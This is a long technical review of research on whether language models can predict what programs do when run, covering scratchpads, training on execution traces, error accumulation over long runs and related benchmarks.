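A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In an experiment by He and colleagues, four-layer transformers were trained without written steps on a tracking task that fixed-depth circuits can solve perfectly. On sequences of 128 steps, they got only a quarter of the answers right.

Proofs that transformers cannot solve a problem usually don't show when a particular model must fail, because they concern inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays the same. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated when a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu guarantees failure. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, it guarantees failure only for prompts whose token count has more than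 10³⁴ digits. Ordinary test questions have a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

A transformer can also follow more steps than it has layers. One can combine 1,024 successive rearrangements of five objects in ten rounds by merging neighboring pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers followed such sequences in a single pass, after training that gave them the correct intermediate result at every position. Those with two layers managed about 8 steps, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Large language models have dozens of layers, so limited depth alone does not explain why they fail on programs that run for five or ten steps.

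### Scratchpads

Researchers showed that written steps help with output prediction before most of these theorems existed. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, worked with a 137-billion-parameter model of the kind that Austin and colleagues had found so poor at the task. They argued that part of the trouble was having to produce the answer in one forward pass. Their remedy was a scratchpad, a space in which the model writes intermediate results before its answer. For programs, the scratchpad held an execution trace. In a simplified version of the format, part of the third pass of the NAND loop on 00110 would look like this:

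```text
line:  dp0 = cnt1
state: cnt0=1  cnt1=1  ans=1  dp0=1  dp1=1
line:  dp1 = cnt0 + 1
state: cnt0=1  cnt1=1  ans=1  dp0=1  dp1=2
line:  ans += dp1
state: cnt0=1  cnt1=1  ans=3  dp0=1  dp1=2
line:  cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
state: cnt0=1  cnt1=2  ans=3  dp0=1  dp1=2
```

Every step now needs only the line above it and one line of code, which is easy to fit into a single forward pass.

Nye and colleagues first tested a model on 200 synthetic Python programs with small numbers, simple loops and if-statements, drawing three random inputs for each. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model got 11% right when it answered directly and 26.5% when it first wrote out the intermediate steps in a scratchpad. After further training on 400 such programs, the scores rose to 20% and 41.5%. The 26.5% depends on lenient grading, because the model kept giving its final value the wrong variable name.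 Under the original grading rule, that score would have been close to zero.

The results on programs written by people were more mixed. The researchers tested the model on 212 short Python problems whose traces fitted within its limit of 512 output tokens. A problem counted as solved only if the model correctly predicted the output for all three of its inputs. After training on 374 other problems, the model did better without the scratchpad, solving 10.3% directly and 5.1% with it. When the researchers added 17,000 programs written by the model itself to the training data, the scratchpad score rose to 17.3% and the direct score fell to 5.1%. With millions of further examples, including traces of contest submissions, the scratchpad score reached 26.6%.

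To benefit from the traces, the model apparently has to write the steps when it solves the problem. Nye and colleagues checked this on the addition of long numbers by training a model with scratchpads and then training it again to answer directly. It did no better than a model that had never seen a scratchpad, so the extra information during training does not seem to account for the gain.

The format's main drawback is its length. A complete trace of the NAND loop on 501 copies of 01 would contain about 6,000 executed lines, each followed by a full list of variables.

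### How far models get without written steps

Current models still depend heavily on written steps. In the October 2026 benchmark, switching reasoning on raised accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how little sequential work models can do without written steps. Those studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. When answering directly, none of the large open models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could handle more than six words with at least 80% accuracy. With long reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. In theory, a network could do the task without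 written reasoning, because it can look up all the words at the same time and addition is in TC⁰, so the models had apparently not learned to use the depth they had. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), models failed even sooner on state machines, which move from one state to another according to fixed rules. Without reasoning, models failed completely when they had to carry out two moves in one reply. Reasoning restored much of their accuracy.

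Chained lookups are a purer test of sequential work, because each one needs the result of the one before. For example, a question might ask for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written reasoning, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes still used hidden reasoning.

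Part of the difficulty is remembering the facts. When Greenblatt put tables with all the necessary facts into the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question that required two or three lookups and more than 75% of those that required four. This version is close to output prediction, because a program that uses the value from one dictionary as the key to the next does the same thing.

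The Gemini scores also relied on filler, here the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, the model got 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step questions right. He et al. point out that filler can add only width, since its content is fixed in advance and carries no result from one pass to the next. This is consistent with Greenblatt's finding, because three lookups need far less depth than a large model has, and the extra width may help the model use that depth.

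Filler does not replace real steps on longer sequences. He and colleagues trained small transformers to track rearrangements with written steps, and the networks were always right on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. When they replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. They also gave open Qwen3 models the task in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. No model in the family got above 3% without reasoning, even on a task that simple counting would solve.

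*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without readable intermediate steps, and computes upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Such a bound rules out longer hidden computations, but those a trained model actually carries out may be much shorter.

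Written steps matter much less when a question needs little sequential work. In Kurtulush's tests, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 39.9% of a set of grade-school math problems when answering directly and 93.8% with written steps. On multiple-choice science questions, it scored 94.5% directly and 95.2% with written steps. Written steps can even lower scores. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7B wrote correct Python functions for 74.4% of the HumanEval problems when told to answer directly, but for only 45.7% when told to reason first.

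## Training models on records of execution

Language models learn to program mostly from source code, which doesn't show what programs do when they run. In 2025, researchers at Meta applied the idea behind Nye and colleagues' scratchpads on a far larger scale by training the Code World Model on records of execution. The model can write out, line by line, what a Python program does as it runs. Training on such records greatly improves output prediction, but so far it has done much less for other programming tasks.

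### How a code world model learns

A code world model is a language model trained on execution traces to predict the next line run and the resulting state. Researchers collect the traces by running programs under a tracer, a tool that interrupts the interpreter at each line and records the local variables. One of the examples in *CWM* uses this function, called with the inputs 1 and 3:

```python
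def f(a, b):
    y = a
    for i in range(b):     # i is 0, then 1, then 2
        y += y * i         # add y times i to y
    return y
```

In the trace below, the state after each executed line appears to its right. Two dots mean a value has not changed, which keeps the trace short. This example omits the special markers that separate the parts in the real format.

```text
f(1, 3)              {"a": "1",  "b": "3"}
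y = a                {"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "1"}
for i in range(b):   {"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "..", "i": "0"}
y += y * i           {"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "..", "i": ".."}
for i in range(b):   {"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "..", "i": "1"}
y += y * i           {"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "2",  "i": ".."}
for i in range(b):   {"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "..", "i": "2"}
y += y * i           {"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "6",  "i": ".."}
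for i in range(b):   {"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "..", "i": ".."}
return y             returns "6"
```

During training, the model receives the source code followed by the trace, and learns to predict each token of the trace from the text before it. The trace is always correct because it comes from a real run. When the trained model predicts a run, it receives only the source code and the call. It writes a line and a state, continues from what it has just written, and stops when it reaches the return value. No interpreter checks the trace as the model writes it.

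Meta first trained its model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion, of which 30% was data about what code does. This data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions, 70,000 traces of solutions to contest problems, and traces of unit tests from more than 21,000 software repositories. The researchers also used another language model to rewrite 75 million function traces as step-by-step descriptions in ordinary language, which can skip the repetitive parts of a loop. The rest of this data was mainly 3 million records of software agents trying to fix bugs. Meta then trained the model on programming, math and software repair through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

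### Better predictions, but no better repairs

Meta's researchers trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data to find out what each kind contributed. They tested the models on CRUXEval and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. The training data for all three models below also included pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.

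| Data added to the pull requests | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised the output prediction score by 29 percentage points but left the software repair score unchanged. A model can therefore score much higher on CRUXEval without getting better at fixing software. Traces also hardly changed the probability the models assigned to the correct fixes, so the unchanged repair score is not just a matter of luck in a few tasks. Still, with 500 tasks, chance could hide a real gain of two or three points.

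Predicting execution may still be useful for repair, even though the traces did not help these small models. An agent working on SWE-bench can run the project's code, so it has less need to predict what the code will do. The models may also have been held back by other weaknesses, such as not knowing how to work through a repair with tools, which would explain why the agent records did help. The finished 32-billion-parameter model solved 53.9% of the tasks with a single attempt at each, but the experiment with small models can't show how much the traces contributed to that result.

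Training on traces also does little for models that write code without an interpreter, so access to one is probably not the whole explanation. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, added several kinds of traces to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The models trained on traces scored between 53.7% and 58.5% on HumanEval, compared with 56.7% for a model trained without them. But the models did not write traces while solving the problems, and training on intermediate steps may help little if the model then skips them, as Nye and colleagues found with addition.

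A more direct test would have a model trace its own draft, compare the predicted output with the intended one, and revise the code if they differ. *CWM* contains isolated examples of a similar process. In one, the model writes a program to solve a contest problem, predicts the program's output on several small inputs, and then runs it to check the predictions. The examples show that the model can do this, but not how often it leads to better code.

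### Traces compared with ordinary reasoning

The Code World Model can predict an output by writing a trace or by reasoning in ordinary language. On CRUXEval, it was right 88% of the time with full traces and 94% with reasoning. The traces averaged 497 tokens, compared with 1,164 for the reasoning.

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored higher with traces (87.3%) than with reasoning (83.3%). Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning score by about 11 points and barely changed the trace score, making reasoning the better method. None of the reinforcement learning tasks asked for the output of a given program, so practice in programming, math and repair seems to have improved the model's reasoning about execution too. Without either method, the model's score depends heavily on the test. It was 66.6% in the comparison with traces but 83.4% in a separate comparison of models without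 reasoning. Qwen3-32B, an open model of the same size, scored 72.5% in that second comparison.

Neither method is always better. In one example, a function goes through the list [1, 3, -1, 1, -2, 6] and inserts a copy of an item on each pass. Each insertion moves the later items along, so the copied item is always a 1, and the result begins with seven ones. The trace was correct because it recorded the whole list after every change. When the model reasoned in words, it took the item to be 3 on the fourth pass and got the wrong answer.

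In the other example, a function is called with the string 'hosu' and the letter 'o', and begins with this line:

```python
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
```

The letter is in position 1, and 4 divided by 3 and rounded down is also 1, so `i` is 0. The model wrote 1 when it used the trace format, which treats the whole line as one step. It got 0 when it worked through each part in ordinary language. A trace records the program's state, but it can't split a difficult line into smaller steps unless the format allows it.

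Individual steps in the traces are very accurate. On CRUXEval, 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the executed lines matched the real run exactly, while 88.0% of the outputs were right. If errors in the states were independent, a run with ten states would be free of them only 73% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in a minority of the runs, as one would expect if a wrong state usually leads to more.

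### Predicting termination and running time

A finite trace can never show that a program would run forever. To test whether the Code World Model could still predict termination, the researchers assembled HaltEval-prelim, a set of 230 short Python programs. Half stop on every input. For the other half, the model has to name an input on which the program never stops, and the researchers accept the answer if the program is still running after five seconds.

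When asked whether programs would stop, the Code World Model answered 94% correctly with reasoning. Qwen3-32B, which did not go through Meta's training on traces, did equally well. Without reasoning, the Code World Model scored 37% and Qwen3-32B scored 49%, while always answering that the program stops would have scored 50%. These results show that reasoning helped both models a lot, but they give no evidence that training on traces helped them predict termination. They don't contradict Turing's proof, which concerns only methods that must work for every program.

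In one example, a function `g` calls itself three times in a nested expression. The model calculated `g` for the inputs 1 to 6, got 1 each time, and concluded that `g` returns 1 for every positive number and that the whole program therefore always stops. This conclusion is correct, and reaching it this way takes far less work than following every possible run, but the model inferred it from a pattern without proving it. Meta's researchers warn that success on such small programs may not carry over to real software, where loops that end may outnumber those that don't by hundreds or thousands to one.

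The model also had to predict time complexity, which describes how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. On BigO(Bench), a test of this skill, the Code World Model scored 41.3% and Qwen3-32B 39.0%. A model gets credit for a problem only if it is right for every complexity class that occurs among the problem's solutions. For memory use, Qwen3-32B scored higher, at 15.1% against 12.3% for the Code World Model. When the models had to write programs with a required time complexity, the Code World Model succeeded 31.3% of the time and Qwen3-32B 29.1%. These differences are small, and the models differ in much more than their exposure to traces.

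### Why strings are difficult

Most of the Code World Model's wrong predictions on CRUXEval involve strings. In *Debugging code world models* (February 2026), Babak Rahmani attributes this mainly to tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens.

One of the failures involves `rsplit`, a Python method that splits a string at a separator, starting from the right. Splitting "a-.-.b" at "-." at most twice gives ['a', '', 'b'], but the model predicted ['a', '-', 'b']. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but the tokens of the full string are "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b", which do not include it. To find the separator, the model has to work from the characters in each token rather than match whole tokens, as it could when looking for a number in a list.

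Rahmani then tested chains of functions, in which each function transforms the result of the one before. The string functions did things like add a prefix, rotate the letters or change their case. The test used only 15 functions that the model got right at least 90% of the time on their own, with an average of 95.3%. There were 100 chains of each length:

| Functions in the chain | Correct |
|---|---|
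| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 25% |

If errors were independent, an accuracy of 95.3% per function would give about 91% for chains of two functions and 79% for chains of five. The real scores are far lower, so something about the chains must make the functions harder. The tokenization explanation fits, because each function can produce an unusual string that breaks into quite different tokens.

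With other kinds of data, such as numbers, lists and sets, the model got every chain of five functions right. But the test used only ten chains for each of seven kinds of data, and a model with a true accuracy of 75% would get all ten right about once in eighteen attempts. Many of these functions were also very simple. Some returned their input unchanged or added a zero to a list, whereas several of the string functions contained loops. Part of the gap may therefore come from the functions rather than the type of data.

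Rewriting the programs improved accuracy modestly. Rahmani broke complicated expressions into separate lines and replaced some string methods with loops over single characters, so that more of the intermediate values appeared in the trace. The score on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, but Rahmani rewrote only programs the model had already failed, so the score could not go down. For chains of five string functions, the same kind of rewriting raised accuracy only from 25% to 28%.

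### Losing the place in a program

*Debugging code world models* also tested the model on long sequences of rearrangements, using five variables and lines like this one:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d
```

The line gives each variable the old value of another, so this is a version of the five-object problem. With a trace, the model can work through it one line at a time. But the Code World Model's accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer, and collapsed beyond 64 steps.

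In most of the errors, the model wrote down a line that was not the next one in the program, but usually updated the values correctly for that line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step and the model predicted only the state, it was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps, which corresponds to roughly one mistake in every 1,200 updates. The lines in these programs all look alike, and the trace contains their text but not their line numbers, so the model could easily lose its place. An ordinary interpreter avoids this problem by storing its position in the program.

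### How much detail to write down

The Code World Model writes one state per line of code, but a trace can be more or less detailed. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared several formats by training the same Llama model on each. The most detailed format follows bytecode, the simpler instructions that Python translates each line into before running it. For example, a line that searches a string for a comma becomes five instructions, which load the string, find its search method, load the comma, call the method and return the result.

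They also varied how much of the execution history the model is given. Some formats keep the whole history in the text. In the format they call a dynamic scratchpad, the model receives only the current state, predicts the next one, and then repeats the process from that new state. They tested the models on CRUXEval and on just under 100 functions with nested loops from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems.

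| What the model writes | CRUXEval | Nested loops |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| Each line with all variables, history kept | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Each line with changed variables, history kept | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| Each line, current state only | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| Each bytecode instruction, current state only | 73.5% | 78.5% |

Models did much better with any kind of trace than with none. Finer detail made no difference on CRUXEval, because smaller steps are easier to predict but there are more of them. With only the current state in view, the models predicted 96.3% of states correctly by line and 98.8% by instruction, but a typical function took 8 lines or 39 instructions. Many of the errors involved calls to built-in string methods, which are still single steps in bytecode. The instruction format did better than the comparable line format on functions with nested loops,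 which contain more calculations that bytecode can divide into smaller steps.

Keeping only the current state helps when runs are long. The researchers ran one test program, a four-bit binary counter, on nine inputs. The model that kept the whole history with all variables got four right, and the one that kept only the current state got eight. For the largest input, it had to make 14,055 correct predictions in a row. Nine inputs to one simple program are not much evidence, but they show that a long run need not be a barrier if the text stays short.

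This format has to store some information that the history would otherwise show. If a loop goes through the letters a, b and a, the current letter alone doesn't show whether the loop is at the first a or the last. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues therefore extended the state with a counter for each loop.

### Skipping parts of a run

Programmers rarely want to see every line of a run, so they use a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line and shows its variables. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained the Code World Model to imitate one. The new training data contained commands between the program's states, such as "step over this function call" or "continue to this line", and the model had to predict the state after each command. It thus learned to skip any number of lines without writing them out.

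On CRUXEval, the new model was right 77.9% of the time when it jumped from the start of a function straight to its return value, compared with 58.1% for the original Code World Model. When the prompt also included the line with the return statement, the new model reached 83.2%, not far below the 88% that the original scored with full traces. Training can therefore teach a model to predict more of a run without writing out the steps, at least on short functions. Accuracy still fell as the model had to skip a larger share of the run.

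The model can also work backward from a result to an input that could have produced it. It found a valid input for 66.5% of the CRUXEval functions. In both directions, it usually predicted the right line of code, and most of its mistakes were in variable values. That is the opposite of what happened with the long rearrangements, probably because the lines of an ordinary function are easier to tell apart.

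### Rewarding correct steps

All of these methods teach a model by showing it correct traces. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model produce its own attempts and rewards them. The simplest reward depends only on the final output, so a model gets full credit for a right answer that it reached through wrong steps. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes CodeThinker, a method that also rewards the steps.

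The model divides the program into blocks, reasons about each block in words, and then writes down the program's state at the end of that block. A whole loop counts as one block. In one example, a loop adds up the numbers from 0 to 999, and the model may give the total of 499,500 without listing all thousand passes. The model can take shortcuts within a block but must give the correct state at the end.

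The reward for the steps is

2 × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

Here *c*ₜ is 1 if block *t* and all the blocks before it are correct, and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*ₜ is larger for blocks with more branching. A correct final output earns another 2 points, but only if every block is correct. If a program has four equally weighted blocks and the first mistake is in the third, the model gets 1 point for the steps and nothing for the output, even if the output is right.

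Qin and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming. The trained model averaged 82.57% on output prediction in CRUXEval and two similar tests, compared with 79.20% for the best earlier method. Most of the benefit came from reinforcement learning in general, without which the average was 72.68%. In a version that lacked the method's special way of choosing attempts, also removing the rule that withholds credit after the first mistake lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

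A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 92.05%, while the Code World Model averaged 75.02%. That gap is hard to interpret, because the Code World Model's CRUXEval score in this comparison was 79.65%, far below the 94.0% that Meta reported with reasoning. CodeThinker raised the smaller model's average on code-writing tests by only 0.13 points, from 72.23% to 72.36%. Its math average rose more, from 43.26% to 48.59%, without any additional training.

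The training also made the steps more reliable. Qin and colleagues measured how much of each program the model got through before its first wrong block, and the average rose from 14.62% to 55.08%. A run with no wrong blocks counts as 100%, so at most 55.08% of the runs can have been entirely correct. Yet 82.57% of the outputs were right, so the model reached the right output despite an error somewhere in its steps in at least 27% of all cases, even though it was trained specifically to connect its answers to correct steps. Some of these errors may only be blocks divided in the wrong place.

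## Long runs and the values in between

Most of the tests described so far use short runs. Ordinary software may run for millions of steps, and a programmer looking for a bug often needs to know a value partway through as well as the final output. Models have more trouble with these intermediate values and with long runs. Researchers agree on the effect of length but have disagreed sharply about its cause.

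### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model simulates a program and gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. It then gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. The NAND loop takes 1,002 steps on 501 copies of 01. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step would complete that run without a mistake about 37% of the time, and one with 99.99% accuracy would do so about 90% of the time.

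Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find how long a run can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. The answer is ln *s* / ln *p*. For an even chance of success, it gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no mistake |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a model follow runs ten times as long.

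Real models may not follow this formula. A model that finds a shortcut, such as the closed form for this loop, doesn't go through all 1,002 steps. A model that writes out its reasoning may notice and correct a mistake. Also, some wrong values never affect the output.

Errors also need not be independent, so the same average accuracy per step can produce very different numbers of correct runs. If a model gets 99.9% of all steps right across 1,000 runs of 1,002 steps each, it makes 1,002 mistakes. Every run fails if each contains at least one mistake, but 999 runs are correct if all the mistakes fall in a single run.

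Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent-error formula fits real results poorly. They used about 200,000 prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying long numbers. They propose that a model makes a slight error each time it looks up earlier text, that these errors add up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold.

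Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate *r*, and the other, *q*, roughly counts the kinds of wrong answer that compete with the right one. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). The table compares this with the independent-error formula, with both set to give 63.2% at length 100:

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
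|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.5% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 40.0% | 22.1% |
| 400 | 16.0% | 6.1% |

As errors accumulate, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops steeply. This can look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the errors build up gradually.

The formula fits most of the results well, but that doesn't prove the explanation behind it, because a version that treats the small errors as uncorrelated fits about equally well. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and fit only after the prompt required a particular method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

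### The same program on a longer input

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* compares short and long runs of the same program. Its 400 cases come from 371 programs. Of the cases, 318 use hard contest programs from LiveCodeBench and 22 use very difficult ones from CodeContests, both collections of programming problems. Another 30 use textbook algorithms, and the last 30 are the NetworkX cases.

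Each case has four questions. Two of them concern the final output, on a shorter and a longer input. The other two use the longer input and a version of the program with a checkpoint, a few added lines that print certain variables and stop the run. One checkpoint is inside a loop and the other comes right after it. These are the questions for the NAND loop:

| Question | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
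| Output, short run | 00110 | 9 |
| Output, long run | 501 copies of 01 | 251502 |
| State inside the loop | 501 copies of 01 | `ans` 63250, `cnt1` 500, `dp1` 500 |
| State after the loop | 501 copies of 01 | `ans` 251502, `cnt1` 2, `dp1` 2 |

The checkpoint inside this loop stops the run at the start of the 502nd pass. A model that let that pass finish would wrongly answer 63252, 2 and 2. To answer correctly, a model has to stop at the right point as well as get the arithmetic right.

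The researchers tested four models with tools off, three of them both with high reasoning and with reasoning off. Of the 11,200 planned predictions, 49 produced no reply, and 47 of those were from GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning off. The table gives the share of replies that were correct:

| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
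| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The four models are much closer on short runs than on the other questions. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Qwen3.8-27B by 11 points on short runs, 33 on long ones and 49 on the states. A test limited to the outputs of short runs would hide most of this difference.

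The models fail almost all the NetworkX cases, which lowers every nonzero score in the table. Excluding these cases raises GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two state questions to 70.8% and 68.6%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's score with high reasoning still falls from 98.9% on short runs to 76.8% on long ones.

Well-known algorithms were not consistently easier. Over all four questions, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning scored 82.5% on the textbook algorithms and 80.7% on the Python contest programs, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.0% and 43.4%.

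The researchers also compared each model's answers to the output questions for a short and a long run of the same Python program. In 528 of 2,397 comparisons, the model was right only on the short run, and in 147 it was right only on the long one. With high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26. With reasoning off, they were much closer, at 189 and 121. Without reasoning, these models often failed on short runs too, so their accuracy had less room to fall on long ones.

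### Why length may not be the cause

These comparisons don't prove that length itself causes the errors. A different input can also make the program take other branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The researchers didn't measure how many pairs of runs follow similar branches, and they ran no control in which only the number of loop passes changed. The state questions differ in even more ways, because they add a checkpoint and require several named values in a structured format.

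A model can also get the output of a long run right but the state wrong. In the NAND loop, a model can use the formula for `ans` to find the output without the other two variables, but the state question requires all three. As CodeThinker's results showed, a model can get the output right even after getting steps wrong.

The researchers then tested whether models made more errors on longer runs when the type of question was the same. They used 8,721 predictions on Python programs, leaving out NetworkX, and adjusted for the model, the type of question and the source of the program. Each doubling of run length multiplied the odds of an error by an estimated 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.11. The corresponding figure for the largest state reached during the run was 1.02. Neither figure is clearly different from 1, the value that would mean no effect.

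This is consistent with the large drop between short and long runs. The analysis adjusts for the type of question, which removes the average difference between the two output questions, so it mostly compares different programs. A simple loop with 10,000 passes may well be easier to predict than a complicated algorithm with 500 steps.

Cut-off replies are another possible cause. About 11% of all replies broke the required format, including 429 from Qwen3.8-27B with high reasoning but only 18 from GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning. Correct answers in the wrong format still counted as correct. The researchers had no record of why each reply ended. They can't tell how many models ran out of room, or whether a wrong answer came from a bad calculation, a misread input or a copying mistake.

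### Earlier questions about states and paths

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, were early to test models on what happens inside a run. Their benchmark, REval, contains 3,152 problems based on programs from HumanEval and ClassEval. For a given input and line of code, the model has to predict whether the line runs at all, which is called coverage. It also has to predict the value and type of a variable after that line, the next line to run, and the program's output. These were the results for fifteen models:

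| Question | GPT-4 Turbo | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the line run? | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Variable's value and type | 71.4% | 35.6% |
| Next line to run | 57.7% | 19.4% |
| Output | 82.6% | 61.8% |

The average for coverage is weaker evidence than it looks, since every answer is yes or no and a guess is often right. More surprisingly, models correctly predicted the output about three times as often as the next line to run. A model that simulated the program to get its output should know which line runs next, so this suggests that models got many outputs some other way. However, the questions differ in how easy they are to guess, and a model can guess outputs such as True or False with little knowledge of the run.

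REval also measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, on the assumption that each question in the table requires the knowledge needed for the one before. A model gets 1 point if all four answers are right, 1/2 if only the output is wrong, 1/4 if only the first two answers are right, and 1/8 if only the first is right. Every other pattern gets 0, including a right output after a wrong variable value. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.5, and the average across models was 10.3.

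The assumption behind this score is too strict in some cases. After an ordinary assignment, the next line is often the same whatever value the variable has, so a model can predict the line correctly but get the value wrong without being inconsistent.

The wording of the questions also affected the results. *CodeMind* (2024) found that the same models scored higher at predicting the outputs of the same programs with its own prompt, which included a worked example. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) criticizes REval for following only the path that one input produces. Its own benchmark, DexBench, also tests whether a model can work out what would make the program take a different path.

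REval's scores are for models from early 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.5% on states inside a loop, which is lower than GPT-4 Turbo's 71.4% on single variables, but the newer questions are much harder because they usually require several values at once, deep inside a run of a much larger program.

### When the model already has the procedure

A model that fails on a long run may have misunderstood the program, or it may have understood it and made a slip while carrying it out. To study slips alone, Sinha and colleagues put everything the models needed for an addition task, both the numbers and the instructions, in the prompt. GPT-5 handled 2,176 words in one reply at the researchers' standard of 80% accuracy, which corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step by the independent-error formula.

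Another version of the task spreads the work over many turns. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models attempted this without written reasoning, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

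A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but the model started out much better than that, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by checking each addition separately, without penalizing a model again for an earlier wrong total.

They suspected two causes. The conversation gets longer with each turn, and it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, they rewrote the earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in a likely way will tend to follow errors with more errors.

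Models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but inserted errors made them worse too. The errors did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because the software removes old reasoning from the conversation. Deleting old turns helped models without reasoning, much as keeping only the current state helped the models that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained on traces.

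Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but made their replies so long that they reached the length limit sooner. The Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Models seem to have trouble keeping track of the total. They were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly over many turns, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

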